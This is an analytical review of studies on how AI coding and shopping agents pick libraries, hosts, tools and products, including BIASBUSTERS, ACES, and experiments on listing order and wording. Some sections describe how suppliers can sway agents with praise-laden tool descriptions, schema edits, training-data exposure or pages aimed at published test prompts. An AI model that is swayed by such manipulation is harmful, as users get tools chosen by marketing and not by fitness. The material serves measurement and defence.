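Two studies reached very different counts from the same dataset, AIDev, which collects pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that coding agents opened on GitHub. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 of them in four languages and counted 2,128 new dependencies, meaning outside packages that a project newly declares it needs. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) covered all 33,596 agent pull requests in AIDev's set of popular projects, across seven package ecosystems.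 It found 53,277 dependency changes, 45% of them additions. That is about 24,000 additions, roughly eleven times the first study's count, from about 25% more pull requests.

The extra languages may account for some of this, but the extraction rules probably account for more. Twist and Zhang found that 38% of the 7,480 TypeScript pull requests imported outside libraries, but only nine added new dependencies. Those nine added 95 dependencies, more than ten each on average. One possible explanation is that the parser mostly recognised the dependency lists of brand-new projects, although Twist and Zhang did check 100 diffs per language by hand.

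### Answers without a recorded pick

Ong and Vikati extracted a pick from 85.3% of responses. The other 357 were the 136 clarifying questions, 68 requests for permission to proceed, 71 responses with no identifiable tool, 61 that were empty or nearly so, and 21 in which the agent had misunderstood the prompt.

How a study scores responses without a pick can change its results considerably. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that faults in scoring or task design can misstate performance by up to 100% in relative terms, and that τ-bench, an agent benchmark, counted empty responses as successes. Ong and Vikati avoided this error by calculating shares only from responses with a pick. Those shares describe all requests only if the missing answers would have split in the same way.

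One can work out how much this assumption matters without knowing anything about the missing answers. If an experimenter collects *N* answers and records a pick in *n* of them, *k* of which go to one option, that option's share of all answers must lie between

*k*/*N* and (*k* + *N* − *n*)/*N*

The lower bound assumes that none of the missing answers would have gone to the option, and the upper bound that all of them would. For feature flags, the subagents recorded 80 picks from 135 answers, and 55 of the picks were self-written code. The published share is 69%, but the share of all answers could be from 40.7% (55/135) to 81.5% (110/135).

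| Category | Leading choice | Share of recorded picks | Answers without a pick | Possible share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic testing and release | GitHub Actions | 152 of 162 (94%) | 18 of 180 | 84–94% |
| Payments | Stripe | 64 of 70 (91%) | 20 of 90 | 71–93% |
| Authentication | own code | 52 of 109 (48%) | 26 of 135 | 39–58% |
| Feature flags | own code | 55 of 80 (69%) | 55 of 135 | 41–81% |
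| Background jobs | BullMQ | 14 of 55 (25%) | 35 of 90 | 16–54% |

GitHub Actions would remain dominant whatever the missing answers were. For feature flags, the agent's most common choice is probably to write its own code, since the runner-up, LaunchDarkly, had 17 picks and would have needed at least 39 of the 55 missing answers to overtake it. The data do not establish that the agent would write its own code more than half the time.

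The Wilson interval for feature flags, 58–78%, is narrower than these bounds because it covers only chance variation among the recorded picks. More repeats would shrink the interval but would not narrow the bounds if the agent kept asking questions at the same rate. Having a simulated user answer those questions would narrow the bounds. Armature's agents built less themselves once they could ask for approval, so the true share for feature flags may well lie in the lower half of the range between the bounds.

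The bounds also assume that every recorded label is correct. If only 80% of the 55 labels for self-written feature flags were correct, the share found in the hand check across all categories, the lower bound would fall to about 33%.

### Figures from hosting companies

Even a perfectly recorded test shows only what agents do in the test, but hosting companies can see what agents do for real customers. The April 2026 statement that Armature cites comes from Vercel's *Agentic Infrastructure*, which attributes 75% of agent-initiated deployments to Claude Code, 6% to the app builders Lovable and v0, and 1.5% to Cursor. In a June press release, Vercel said that agents initiated more than half of all its deployments, up from under 3% six months earlier.

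These figures don't confirm the February test, in which Claude Code chose Vercel for every JavaScript project, because they count deployments rather than choices of host. Each deployment publishes a version of a project, and a project may be published many times a day. If a developer chose Vercel in 2023 and now has Claude Code update the site, each update counts as an agent deployment although the agent never chose the host. The figures also cover only Vercel's customers, so they cannot show how often agents send projects to Netlify or Railway.

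Figures for newly created resources come closer to measuring a choice. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a statement by Databricks, the company that owns Neon, that agents' share of new Neon databases had risen from 0.1% to 80%. This might seem to settle whether agents usually pick Neon, as in Armature's test, or never do, as in Amplifying's. However, Databricks' figure is the share of Neon's databases that agents create, while the tests measure the share of agents' databases that go to Neon. Bayes' rule connects the two:

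P(Neon | agent) = P(agent | Neon) × P(Neon) / P(agent)

Databricks' 80% is compatible with very different rates of agents choosing Neon. Suppose that agents create half of all new databases. They then choose Neon 8% of the time if it hosts 5% of all new databases (0.8 × 0.05 / 0.5), and 48% of the time if it hosts 30%.

The number of databases is also a poor guide to the number of decisions. According to SiliconANGLE, agents create 97% of database testing and development environments, and they can set up a temporary one in seconds, so one decision to use Neon could produce dozens of databases.

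### Commits and pull requests

Public code shows which product was added and sometimes which agent added it. Many agents sign their commits (saved sets of changes) or open pull requests through an identifiable account. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, found traces of coding agents in 22–29% of 128,018 GitHub projects. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) sampled 1,990 recent public pull requests and found an agent's mark on 17.8% of them, nearly always Claude Code's.

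The marks identify a biased sample of agents' work. Amplifying's *Methodology* treats all its counts as minimums because private repositories aren't visible, developers can turn the marks off, and combining several commits into one during a merge removes them. Counts that depend on an agent's own signature can also vary by 30–40% between measurements.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found that the search method strongly affects which agent activity is detected. Khosravani and Mockus identified 850,157 Claude Code commits by combining methods, but a search for the agent's own account recovered only 3.3% of them. Codex was the largest agent by pull requests but almost absent from commits. Agents mostly built features in pull requests and mostly did maintenance in commits. A study that collects vendor choices from pull requests alone would therefore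 have a lot of data on Codex and little on Claude Code.

Usage data can also contain counting errors. In Amplifying's December data, weekly pull requests from GitHub's Copilot agent fell by 99% in four weeks to 170, and those from Google's Jules fell by almost 100% to nine. In the accompanying text, Amplifying calls the Copilot decline real and describes Jules as a fast riser. Two products from different companies are unlikely to have lost nearly all their users in the same month, so a counting error seems a better explanation.

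Researchers have to look inside the marked changes to learn about defaults. Twist and Zhang did this, and their results overlap with the test picks. Among outside libraries that agents imported in TypeScript pull requests, the testing library Vitest came second with 483, and Drizzle and TanStack's query library were also in the top ten. Jest and Prisma, which Claude Code picked less often than Vitest and Drizzle, were not in the top ten.

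The overlap is weaker evidence than it appears, because an agent that adds a test to a project already using Vitest has to import Vitest even if it would have chosen something else. Jest normally makes its functions available without an import, so counting imports understates its use. New dependencies would be better evidence, but Twist and Zhang found them in only 1.3% of pull requests, and no library was added in more than three of the TypeScript pull requests.

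Agents in these pull requests also used 3,988 different outside libraries, far more than the few favourites in the tests. Twist and Zhang suggest that richer project context leads to broader choices. But much of the variety may come from the projects themselves, since the maintainers of AIDev's popular repositories had chosen most of their libraries before agents began working on them.

Instruction files can also complicate the comparison by fixing a choice in advance. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) searched 22,854 popular, active repositories and found about 6,000 with a CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md file in the main folder. Maintainers also filter which choices survive. In Twist and Zhang's data, they merged 57% of the pull requests that added dependencies, compared with 73% of all pull requests.

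A closer comparison would use marked commits that start new projects, exclude projects with instruction files, and record the first product added in each category. It would still miss private projects, where much commercial software is written.

### Package downloads and spending

Registries such as npm, the main one for JavaScript, publish download counts for almost every library, including those with no company behind them. A steep rise in Drizzle's downloads relative to Prisma's would be consistent with agents spreading their preference for Drizzle. But the counts do not show who chose a package. Automated systems download the same packages again each time they rebuild or test a program, so one busy project can add thousands of downloads. The counts also miss installations that bypass the registry. Amplifying treats the 24.8 million weekly npm downloads of coding agents themselves as a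 minimum, because Claude Code and others now recommend different installers.

Downloads also can't show when an agent wrote its own code instead of using a product. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) looks for evidence of this in surveys and spending data. In a 2026 McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the function with coding agents. Over the same period, purchased software gained share in US investment and tracked installations of commercial products grew. Malo and colleagues caution that the survey answers do not establish how much spending was displaced. The answers also don't show whether a person or an agent had the idea to build. If a manager decides against a subscription and then asks an agent to build a replacement, the manager has made the choice that the tests attribute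 to the agent.

The available evidence on real use therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the shares measured in tests. It supports the weaker claim that agents now set up and publish enough software for their defaults to matter commercially.

### Commercial interest and adaptation

Most of these figures come from companies with something to sell. Armature says its study is part of broader work on influencing agents' choices, and tells vendors that their survival will soon depend on being picked. Vercel released its June figure while introducing products for agents, and Databricks' figure advertises its own database. This doesn't make the numbers false. Armature and Amplifying have no obvious reason to favour Stripe over PayPal, but their interest in making defaults look important could affect which categories they test, which sessions they discard and how they describe the results. For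 example, Ong and Vikati warn vendors that a product the agent doesn't pick is "invisible" to a growing share of new projects, although the agent often recommended unpicked products such as Netlify as alternatives.

The best protection is to publish the raw material, as Armature and Amplifying did for much of their test data. But Amplifying keeps the exact search queries for its market index private, which makes the counts harder to check. The university research teams for VIBench and AIDev do not have the same commercial stake, and both released their labeling rules or code.

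Suppliers also respond to what the tests show. Vercel's *Agents are users, so your software needs evals* is a guide for companies to testing how well agents can use their products. A company that follows such advice may write clearer documentation or remove a sign-up step that agents cannot complete. If agents then pick its product more often, the default has changed, and an older measurement is out of date rather than wrong.

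A supplier can distort the test by targeting its published prompts. It might write web pages that answer those exact prompts, since some agents search before they choose. Its share would then rise more in the test than among ordinary users, who word their requests differently. Published transcripts could unintentionally have a similar effect, because a later model may be trained on them and learn to associate "add payment processing" with Stripe.

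An experimenter can check for this by keeping some prompts secret. If a product's share rises equally on the secret and the published prompts, agents have probably changed their behaviour more generally. If it rises only on the published ones, probably either the supplier has adapted to the test or the training data now reflects it. The secret prompts have to cover the same needs and projects as the published ones. Outsiders cannot inspect them until the experimenter retires them.

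## Choices among interchangeable tools

Unlike an open-ended test, a menu test gives the agent a fixed list of options, so the experimenter can compare its picks with an even split. If every tool on the menu can do the job and the agent still picks one far more often than another, the cause must be the wording of the listings, their order, or something the model learned in training.

The largest test of this kind, *BIASBUSTERS* by Blankenstein and colleagues at the University of Oxford and Microsoft, used roughly 500,000 model runs.

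### Ten groups of five tools

To form clusters of similar services from ToolLLM's catalogue, the researchers picked a few that perform common tasks, such as weather forecasting and translation, and had a program find the services with the most similar names and descriptions. GPT-4 flagged any service that could not do the same task as the rest of its cluster, and the researchers refined the clusters by hand. The result was ten clusters of five services each. GPT-4 also wrote 100 requests per cluster that all five services could satisfy, and the researchers removed any that favoured one provider.

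Each model read a request and the five listings, reasoned briefly and called at most one tool. The order of the listings rotated across the five runs of each request (A B C D E, then B C D E A, and so on), so each tool appeared once in every position. Choosing by position alone would therefore give the five tools equal shares, while choosing by tool alone would spread the choices evenly across positions.

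Rotation leaves tool B directly after tool A in four of the five orders, so a tool's neighbours in the list could still affect how often it is chosen. Blankenstein and colleagues checked this by shuffling the lists at random for GPT-3.5, and no tool's share changed by more than about ten percentage points.

### Distance from equal shares

Blankenstein and colleagues calculate the total variation distance from equal shares twice, once for tools and once for positions. Suppose five tools receive 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5% of the picks. Their shares differ from 20% by 40, 0, 10, 15 and 15 points, which add up to 80, and the distance is half of that, or 0.40. Adding up only the excess above 20% gives the same 40 points. The distance doesn't show how the other tools divide the rest, so the earlier example, with one tool at 60% and four at 10%, also gives 0.40, although it has no clear runner-up.

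For positions, let *Q*ⱼ be the share of choices that go to whichever tool stands in position *j* of a list of *K* tools. The distance is then

δ(position) = ½ Σⱼ |*Q*ⱼ − 1/*K*|

Blankenstein and colleagues average the two distances into one score per model, which can be misleading because models with different habits can get the same score. A model that always picks tool A has a tool distance of 0.80, the maximum for five tools. Its position distance is 0, because the rotation puts A in every position equally often. A model that always picks the first tool has a tool distance of 0 and a position distance of 0.80. Both average 0.40, and so does a model that switches between these two habits. The difference matters because always picking A gives one supplier all the traffic, whereas shuffling the list is enough to spread the picks of a model that always takes the first tool.

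Even an unbiased chooser has a distance above zero, because random picks rarely split exactly evenly and the distance cannot be negative. For *n* independent picks, its expected value is approximately

√( (*K* − 1) / (2π*n*) )

With five tools, this noise floor is about 0.11 for 50 picks and 0.04 for 500. A study with 50 picks could therefore report a distance of 0.11 for a model with no preference. Averaging the distances of several clusters would not solve this, because chance raises each one.

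*BIASBUSTERS* has 500 picks per cluster in each run, from 100 requests that are each repeated with the tools in five different orders. If a model picks the same tool for a given request in every order, only 100 of its choices are independent, and the noise floor for tools rises to 0.08.

### How uneven the picks were

The table gives each model's average over the ten clusters. ToolLLaMA is a small model that the ToolLLM project trained to call tools.

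| Model | Tool distance | Position distance | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.292 | 0.443 | 0.367 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |

All of these figures are well above what chance would produce with 500 picks. Even the lowest, Qwen3's position distance, is about four times that level. DeepSeek's figures varied more between runs than the other models' did.

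Blankenstein and colleagues interpret the combined scores as meaning that 30–40% of selections would have to move to make the outcome fair. That interpretation suits the tool distance, which implies that 28–37% of selections would have to move to give suppliers equal shares, but not an average that includes position. GPT-4.1 mini has the highest combined score because it depends heavily on list order, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet concentrates its selections more on particular tools.

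The averages also hide large differences between clusters. All the models concentrated on a single service for geocoding, which converts addresses to map coordinates, but they spread their picks more evenly among tools for identifying the language of a text. Position mattered most in clusters without a favourite, which suggests that models fall back on list order when nothing else separates the tools. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, though, because a model that picks its favourite tool in all five positions cannot also favour the first position.

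The researchers compared the models' preferences by correlating their shares across all 50 tools. GPT-4.1 mini, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen3 235B tended to favour the same tools, while GPT-3.5 and ToolLLaMA had less in common with the rest. A supplier that one of the first five models rarely chooses will therefore probably do badly with the other four, and using several models would do little to spread traffic among suppliers.

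Changing the settings did not remove the bias. When Blankenstein and colleagues raised GPT-3.5's temperature from 0 to 2, its combined score fell only from about 0.350 to 0.285. Larger Qwen3 models were less biased than smaller ones. Rewording the system prompt changed which tools GPT-3.5 favoured, sometimes drastically, but its picks stayed uneven. In another test with two to four tools from one cluster, the bias depended more on which tools were listed than on how many, so a tool's share depends partly on the tools it is listed with.

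### What the models respond to

The researchers first looked at whether seven features could predict a tool's share: how closely the requests matched the service's general description and the specific function's description, the tool's age, the length of its name and description, its number of parameters, its readability and its count of promotional words. Similarity to the requests was the best predictor. The correlation between a tool's share and the similarity of the requests to the function's description was 0.41 for Qwen and 0.33 for Gemini.

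This evidence is weak. Of the 21 correlations that Blankenstein and colleagues report for three models, two met the usual 5% threshold for significance, and chance alone would produce about one. When they fitted a linear regression on all seven features, *R*², the fraction of the variation in shares explained, ranged from 0.143 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.387 for ToolLLaMA. Seven random features fitted to 50 tools would be expected to give an *R*² of about 7/49, or 0.143, so the features may explain nothing about GPT-4.1 mini's choices. Random forests, which can capture more complicated relationships, often predicted worse than guessing the average share.

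Changing the listings gives stronger evidence, because the tools behind them stay the same. The researchers replaced parts of the listings with random characters and measured the total variation distance between the original and new distributions of picks. For Gemini, scrambling all the tool descriptions and parameter explanations moved the picks by 0.450. Scrambling only the description of the most popular tool in each cluster moved them by 0.419, and swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools moved them by 0.338. Scrambling only the names had smaller and less consistent effects. GPT-3.5 responded less strongly overall, but was also more sensitive to descriptions than to names.

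In one cluster, a swap made the two tools nearly exchange shares, while in another it changed almost nothing. Gemini's picks became more uneven when the researchers scrambled all the descriptions and parameter explanations, with the distance from equal shares rising from a baseline of 0.365 to around 0.42. If the wording of the descriptions were the only source of bias, removing their meaning should have evened out the picks. Something else must also influence the choice, perhaps the remaining parameter names or accidental features of the random text.

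#### Training on one tool's documentation

The tests of coding agents could not separate a product's quality from the model's familiarity with it. Blankenstein and colleagues changed only the familiarity, by continuing to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 3.5 million tokens of generated blog notes, guides and similar texts that repeatedly mentioned one language-identification service. The service's share rose from 0.6% to 12.2% in the first third of the training and ended at 12.8%.

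This shows that exposure in training can create a preference for a tool whose listing and performance have not changed. The effect seems limited, because the service was still below the equal share of 20% and most of the gain came early. The experiment covers only one service and one small model, and its training texts repeated the service's description nearly word for word, unlike real coverage of a popular product. Training a second copy of the model on the same amount of unrelated text would show how much of the change comes from further training of any kind rather than from the service's name and description.

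### Edited descriptions and newer models

Suppliers write their own tool descriptions, so they can exploit this sensitivity. Faghih, Wang and colleagues tested different edits to descriptions without changing the tools in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, the published version of their 2025 paper. Some edits increased a tool's use more than tenfold when it competed with an unedited rival.

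This experiment and *BIASBUSTERS* used older models, but similar effects have appeared in newer ones. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) had GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini choose between pairs of tools, and registered the hypotheses and analysis in advance. Adding four kinds of praise to a tool's description, such as calling it world-class or popular, raised its share of picks by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. A verifiable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, helped about as much as a single superlative, so the models apparently gave no extra weight to claims that could be checked. Wang treats these results as provisional until independent raters have assessed the praise phrases.

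List order also still matters. When the two listings were identical, the first tool's share was 72 points higher than the second's, a split of about 86 to 14. Faghih and colleagues found a similar gap for GPT-4.1 a year earlier.

Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, tested five models in August and September 2026: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. They changed one part of the listing at a time and varied the order. To separate the effects of text and position, they fitted a model in which the probability of choosing the tool in position *i* is

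*P*(*i*) = exp(β*x*ᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β*x*ⱼ + γⱼ)

Here *x*ᵢ is 1 if the tool has the first version of the text and 0 if it has the second, β is the effect of the first version relative to the second, and γᵢ is the effect of the tool's position. The first version multiplies the tool's odds of selection by exp(β).

The parameter schema, the list of inputs a tool accepts, had the largest and most consistent effect. Among effects clearly different from zero, the median was 3.82 for schemas, which multiplies the odds by about 46, and 1.48 for the names of the servers that supply the tools, which multiplies them by about four. Tool names rarely had a clear effect. When two tools for placing an order differed only in a name, all five models picked the first one listed in 92–100% of trials.

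These results seem to conflict with *BIASBUSTERS*, where Blankenstein and colleagues found that scrambling only the text that explains each parameter had the least effect of any change. But Li and colleagues changed the parameters' names and structure instead, and they gave competing tools different schemas so that a model could use the schema to tell the tools apart.

Renaming a single field can change how often models choose a tool. Email tools usually call the recipient field "to". When Li and colleagues renamed it "recipient_id" in one of two otherwise equivalent tools, that tool's share fell to between 1 and 10%. Renaming it "receiver" left the share between 35 and 51%. The models may have taken "recipient_id" to mean an account number, which the user had not supplied. Adding the same explanation of the field to both tools removed the effect, which supports this interpretation.

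The newer studies found opposite position effects in Claude Sonnet 4.6. In Wang's exploratory trials with two neutral listings, it picked the first tool only 21% of the time. In the order-placing task of Li and colleagues, it always picked the first tool unless the schemas differed. The studies used different tasks, prompts and settings, so it is unclear what caused the reversal. Experimenters therefore need to rotate the order of the tools in every new test, because a position effect measured once cannot be subtracted from later results. Lists of shopping results need the same rotation, since position also affects choices there.

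A clear requirement in the request can override the order in which tools are listed. Li and colleagues gave one of two email tools an extra field for sending copies. When the request didn't mention a copy, the models mostly followed list order and picked this tool 45–63% of the time. All five models picked it every time the request asked for a copy, even when it was listed second.

Praise can still lead a model to choose a tool that cannot do the job. In Wang's trials, GPT-5.4 nano sometimes picked a tool whose numerical limit was too small, such as one that could email three people when the task needed 120. It did this in 16% of cases without praise and 51% with it. It never picked a tool that covered the wrong region or language. The errors were most common when the model had to convert units or when the limit was only slightly too small.

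### Are equal shares the right baseline?

Blankenstein and colleagues define bias as favouring a tool for reasons unrelated to its relevance or usefulness. Their tool distance measures this bias only if the five tools in a cluster are equally useful. The researchers grouped tools by descriptions of what the tools do, so those in a cluster may still differ in speed, accuracy or how easily a model can call them correctly. In the weather cluster, one service remained underused even after the researchers made the selection random. They suggest that the model may have had trouble using it correctly.

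Services with the same interface can differ a great deal. Chu, Xiang and Zhang (2026), in *Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents*, sent 200 questions to three web-search services, Tavily, Brave and DuckDuckGo, and had a language model answer from the results. On 85 questions, the two best services led to equally good answers. On 106, the best service beat the runner-up by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing the best service for each question would have improved the answers by 11.8% and cut costs by 37.5% compared with always using the best single service.

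The choice of provider mattered more in another of their tests, in which three providers answered yes-or-no questions that required several steps of reasoning. Their accuracies were 64.3%, 52.0% and 12.3%. Splitting the questions equally among them would give an average accuracy of 42.9%, about 21 points lower than always using the best provider. Yet always using the best of five tools would produce a distance of 0.80, the worst possible score in *BIASBUSTERS*.

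A tool can also deserve a larger share because it is better documented. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,831 MCP servers, programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. They found 3,449 cases in which the description gave a parameter the wrong meaning, which may lead an agent to call the tool incorrectly. They then took ten groups of five equivalent servers and rewrote one description in each group to be accurate, complete and concise. GPT-4o-mini picked the rewritten server 72% of the time.

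Wang and colleagues compare the server's 72% share with an equal share of 20%, but its share before the rewrite would be a better comparison, because the model may already have chosen it more or less often than the others. Even so, 72% is a distance of at least 0.52 from an equal split, which *BIASBUSTERS* would score as severe bias. A user might reasonably prefer the server with accurate documentation.

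However, the models in *BIASBUSTERS* were probably not responding mainly to quality. Their only input was text, which rarely states a service's speed or error rate. When the researchers swapped two descriptions, the models' picks often changed even though the services had not. Wang's results also show that praise without checkable content works as well as a real specification. A model might have learned from its training data that a service is reliable, but it would need the service's name to connect a listing to that information, so scrambling the names should have had a larger and more consistent effect.

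Equal shares are the right baseline for the position distance because rotation puts every tool in every position equally often. Even if the tools differ in quality, no position has better tools than another, so any clear departure from equal shares is a bias.

For tools, the distance from equal shares is better understood as a measure of concentration. It shows how unevenly a model distributes business among suppliers, which matters to those who charge per request. It doesn't show whether the favoured supplier deserves its share. An experimenter could test that by sending the same requests to all five tools, recording their speed and accuracy, and comparing the favourites with the best performers. If a model's favourites were no better than the rest, the case for bias would be much stronger.

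### Filtering, then choosing at random

Blankenstein and colleagues propose identifying which tools can do a job separately from choosing among them. A small model, Qwen3-14B, reads the request and the listings and returns every tool it classifies as capable. A program then picks one of these at random, and the main model has to use it.

The filter was tested on 1,000 requests, each with eight tools, of which two to five could do the job. Of the tools it returned, 99.6% were capable (precision), and it returned 88.6% of all the capable tools (recall). It returned all the capable tools and no others for 69% of the requests.

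The high precision makes the random draw unlikely to pick a useless tool. The lower recall matters for fairness, because a capable tool that the filter omits can't be selected. The filter omitted capable tools most often when there were only two. The published rates imply that it returned both in 163 of 300 such cases and only one in the other 137, where the filter in effect determined the choice. If it tends to omit the same supplier, the bias has moved from the main model to the filter.

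The method still removed most of the measured bias. The tool distance fell from 0.338 to 0.108 and the position distance from 0.422 to 0.079. Both remain above the noise floor of 0.04 for 500 independent picks, probably because the filter is somewhat uneven.

The main drawback for the user is that a random draw ignores quality. If all three question-answering providers that Chu and colleagues tested passed the filter, a third of the questions would go to the one that is right 12.3% of the time. The user would do worse than with an informed choice, but better than with a model that chose the weakest provider most often. The user also pays for a second model call. Repeated requests may go to different providers, which makes errors harder to reproduce and gives more companies access to the user's data.

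Random choice would also give suppliers a new way to game the system, because one that listed the same service under three names would get three chances of being picked. Operators would have to identify duplicates before choosing at random. Li and colleagues had to remove many from their own data because the same tool often appeared in several registries.

If a model mostly follows list order, shuffling the list achieves nearly the same result without a filter, because a model that always picks the first tool in a shuffled list is choosing uniformly at random. Shuffling does not help when a model picks the same favourite wherever it appears in the list, as all the models did with geocoding.

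When performance data are available, an operator can use them instead of chance. The router designed by Chu and colleagues learns from the results of earlier calls. It scores each provider by

*V* = *u* / (1 + τ/*L*)

where *u* is the expected quality of the answer, τ is the delay and *L* is the delay that the operator considers acceptable. A provider with nearly worthless answers gets a score near zero however fast it is. The router also sometimes tries providers whose quality is uncertain. On the reasoning questions, it reached an accuracy of 60.1% with an average delay of 0.65 seconds. Always using the most accurate provider gave about 64% but took almost twice as long. This serves the user better than equal shares, although a new supplier still has to get enough trial calls to prove itself.

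Better listings can also help. Wang presented limits such as the maximum number of recipients as separate fields and removed the sales text. When the weaker tool had carried praise, GPT-5.4 nano picked the capable tool 88% of the time, up from 49%. Such listings make a model less likely to choose a praised tool despite a real limitation, but they do not make choices among equally capable tools any more even.

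In a longer conversation, the operator must also decide whether to pick a tool at random once or before every call. *Tool Selection Bias Amplifies in Multi-turn User–Agent Interactions* reports that models tend to reuse a tool they have already chosen, even after other exchanges with the user, and that this sometimes leads them to pick the wrong tool. A single random draw could therefore determine the supplier for the whole conversation. Some reuse is sensible, for example when a service holds a booking that the user wants to change. As an alternative to random choice, the paper proposes finding and altering the small fraction of a model's neurons that contribute to the bias. This requires access to the model's internals, so people who use a commercial model through its provider's service could not do it themselves.

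## Choices among products that differ in price, rating and position

Most products differ in brand, price and rating, so a baseline can't assume that each would be chosen equally often. An experimenter can instead use a program to set prices, ratings and positions on the page at random, so that a low price is no more likely to go to a good product than to a bad one. If the agent then picks products more often when their prices are low, the price must be the cause.

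Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, did this with a mock online shop called ACES (Agentic e-CommercE Simulator).

### A shop with random listings

The researchers copied eight Amazon listings in each of eight categories, from toilet paper to washing machines. The shop shows each category's eight products in two rows of four, with pictures, titles, prices, ratings and review counts. The agent opens the shop, searches for the category and takes a screenshot. A model that can read images then explains its reasoning and names one product to buy. In the prompt, the researchers tell the model that the shopper has no particular requirements and ask for something that would suit a typical person.

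For the main experiment, a program made 500 versions of each page. It shuffled the products and multiplied each price by a random factor that fell between 0.74 and 1.35 about two thirds of the time. It also changed the review counts and moved each rating by up to 80% of its distance from five stars, so a product rated 4.5 could show anything from 4.1 to 4.9. The program gave one to four products a "Sponsored" tag, another product an "Overall Pick" badge, and another a warning that only a few were left. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each made nearly 4,000 usable choices.

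### Separating the causes

Because everything on the page changes at once, the researchers used a conditional logit model to estimate each effect separately. It gives every product a score, called its utility, and assumes that the agent picks the product with the highest one. For product *j* on page *i*, the utility is

*U*ᵢⱼ = β_pos · *x*ᵢⱼ + Σₜ βₜ *tag*ᵢⱼₜ + β_price ln(*price*ᵢⱼ) + β_rating *rating*ᵢⱼ + β_rev ln(*reviews*ᵢⱼ) + θⱼ + εᵢⱼ

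Here *x*ᵢⱼ records the product's row and column, and *tag*ᵢⱼₜ is 1 if the product carries badge *t* and 0 if it doesn't. The β terms are weights estimated from the choices. The constant θⱼ covers everything about the product that stays the same from page to page, such as its brand, title and picture. The last term, εᵢⱼ, is random. If it follows a particular bell-like curve (the type I extreme value distribution) and *V*ᵢⱼ is the utility without it, the probability of choosing product *j* is

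*P*ᵢ(*j*) = exp(*V*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*V*ᵢₖ)

Li and colleagues used a formula of the same form for tools. Adding Δ to a product's utility multiplies its odds by exp(Δ), so a starting probability π becomes

π′ = π exp(Δ) / (1 − π + π exp(Δ))

For Claude, the Sponsored tag has a weight of −0.135, which multiplies a product's odds of being chosen by exp(−0.135), or 0.874. A product with a 10% chance of being chosen therefore drops to 0.0874 / (0.9 + 0.0874), or 8.9%. The Overall Pick badge has a weight of 1.060, which multiplies the odds by 2.89 and raises the same product's chance from 10% to 24.3%. The table applies this calculation to the other estimates.

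| Change to a product with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Overall Pick badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Bottom row to top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |

All three models favoured cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed products. Their price weights, from −1.6 to −2.2, are close to published estimates of how strongly human shoppers respond to the price of a single brand. Scarcity warnings had no clear effect on Claude or GPT-4.1 and made Gemini slightly less likely to choose a product. Claude's response to the Sponsored tag is the least certain figure in the table, with a 95% interval that ranges between a drop to about 7.8% and almost no change.

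Every model preferred the top row, but they disagreed about columns. If all eight products were identical, an unbiased chooser would pick each place 12.5% of the time. GPT-4.1's weights imply that it would pick the top left corner 37% of the time and any other place no more than about 13%. Claude would pick the second place in the top row 27% of the time and the third 23%, but the top left only 11%. Gemini would pick the third place in the top row most often, at 20%. A shop that ranks its products from left to right therefore can't assume that every agent favours the product it ranks first.

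These differences also change the value of an advertisement. A sponsored tag makes agents less likely to choose a product, but the seller may get a better position in return. By the same calculation, a sponsored move from the bottom row to the top would raise a product's selection rate from 10% to about 25% with Claude, but only to 10.8% with Gemini, where the tag would cancel most of the gain.

The estimates show what causes an agent's choices but not whether those choices serve the shopper, so it is harder to tell which of these responses are mistakes. The Overall Pick badge carried no information in the experiment because a program assigned it at random, but the agent could not have known that. On a real site, the badge may reflect sales or returns and a high rank may reflect relevance, so an agent that trusts them could be making a reasonable inference.

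### The same shelf, different favourites

Allouah and colleagues also ran 1,000 trials per category in which they shuffled the products but left the listings unchanged. Claude picked the Fitbit Inspire in 45% of the fitness-watch trials, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini picked it in about 25%. No model ever chose the Amazon Basics or Arrow staplers. If most shoppers used one of these agents, a product it never chooses could lose nearly all its sales, even though some people would have chosen it themselves.

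A product's share depends on its displayed price and rating as well as the constant θⱼ. That constant is the closest measure in ACES of a default preference for a brand, but it also includes the effects of the title and picture. The model might favor a product because of what it learned about the brand in training, or because of how the title lists the product's features.

To test one part of this, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite the title of one product per category, picked at random from those with at least some sales. They gave it a screenshot, the product's features and the sales of all eight products, and told it not to invent features. They then repeated the test on the same 200 shuffled pages with only that title changed.

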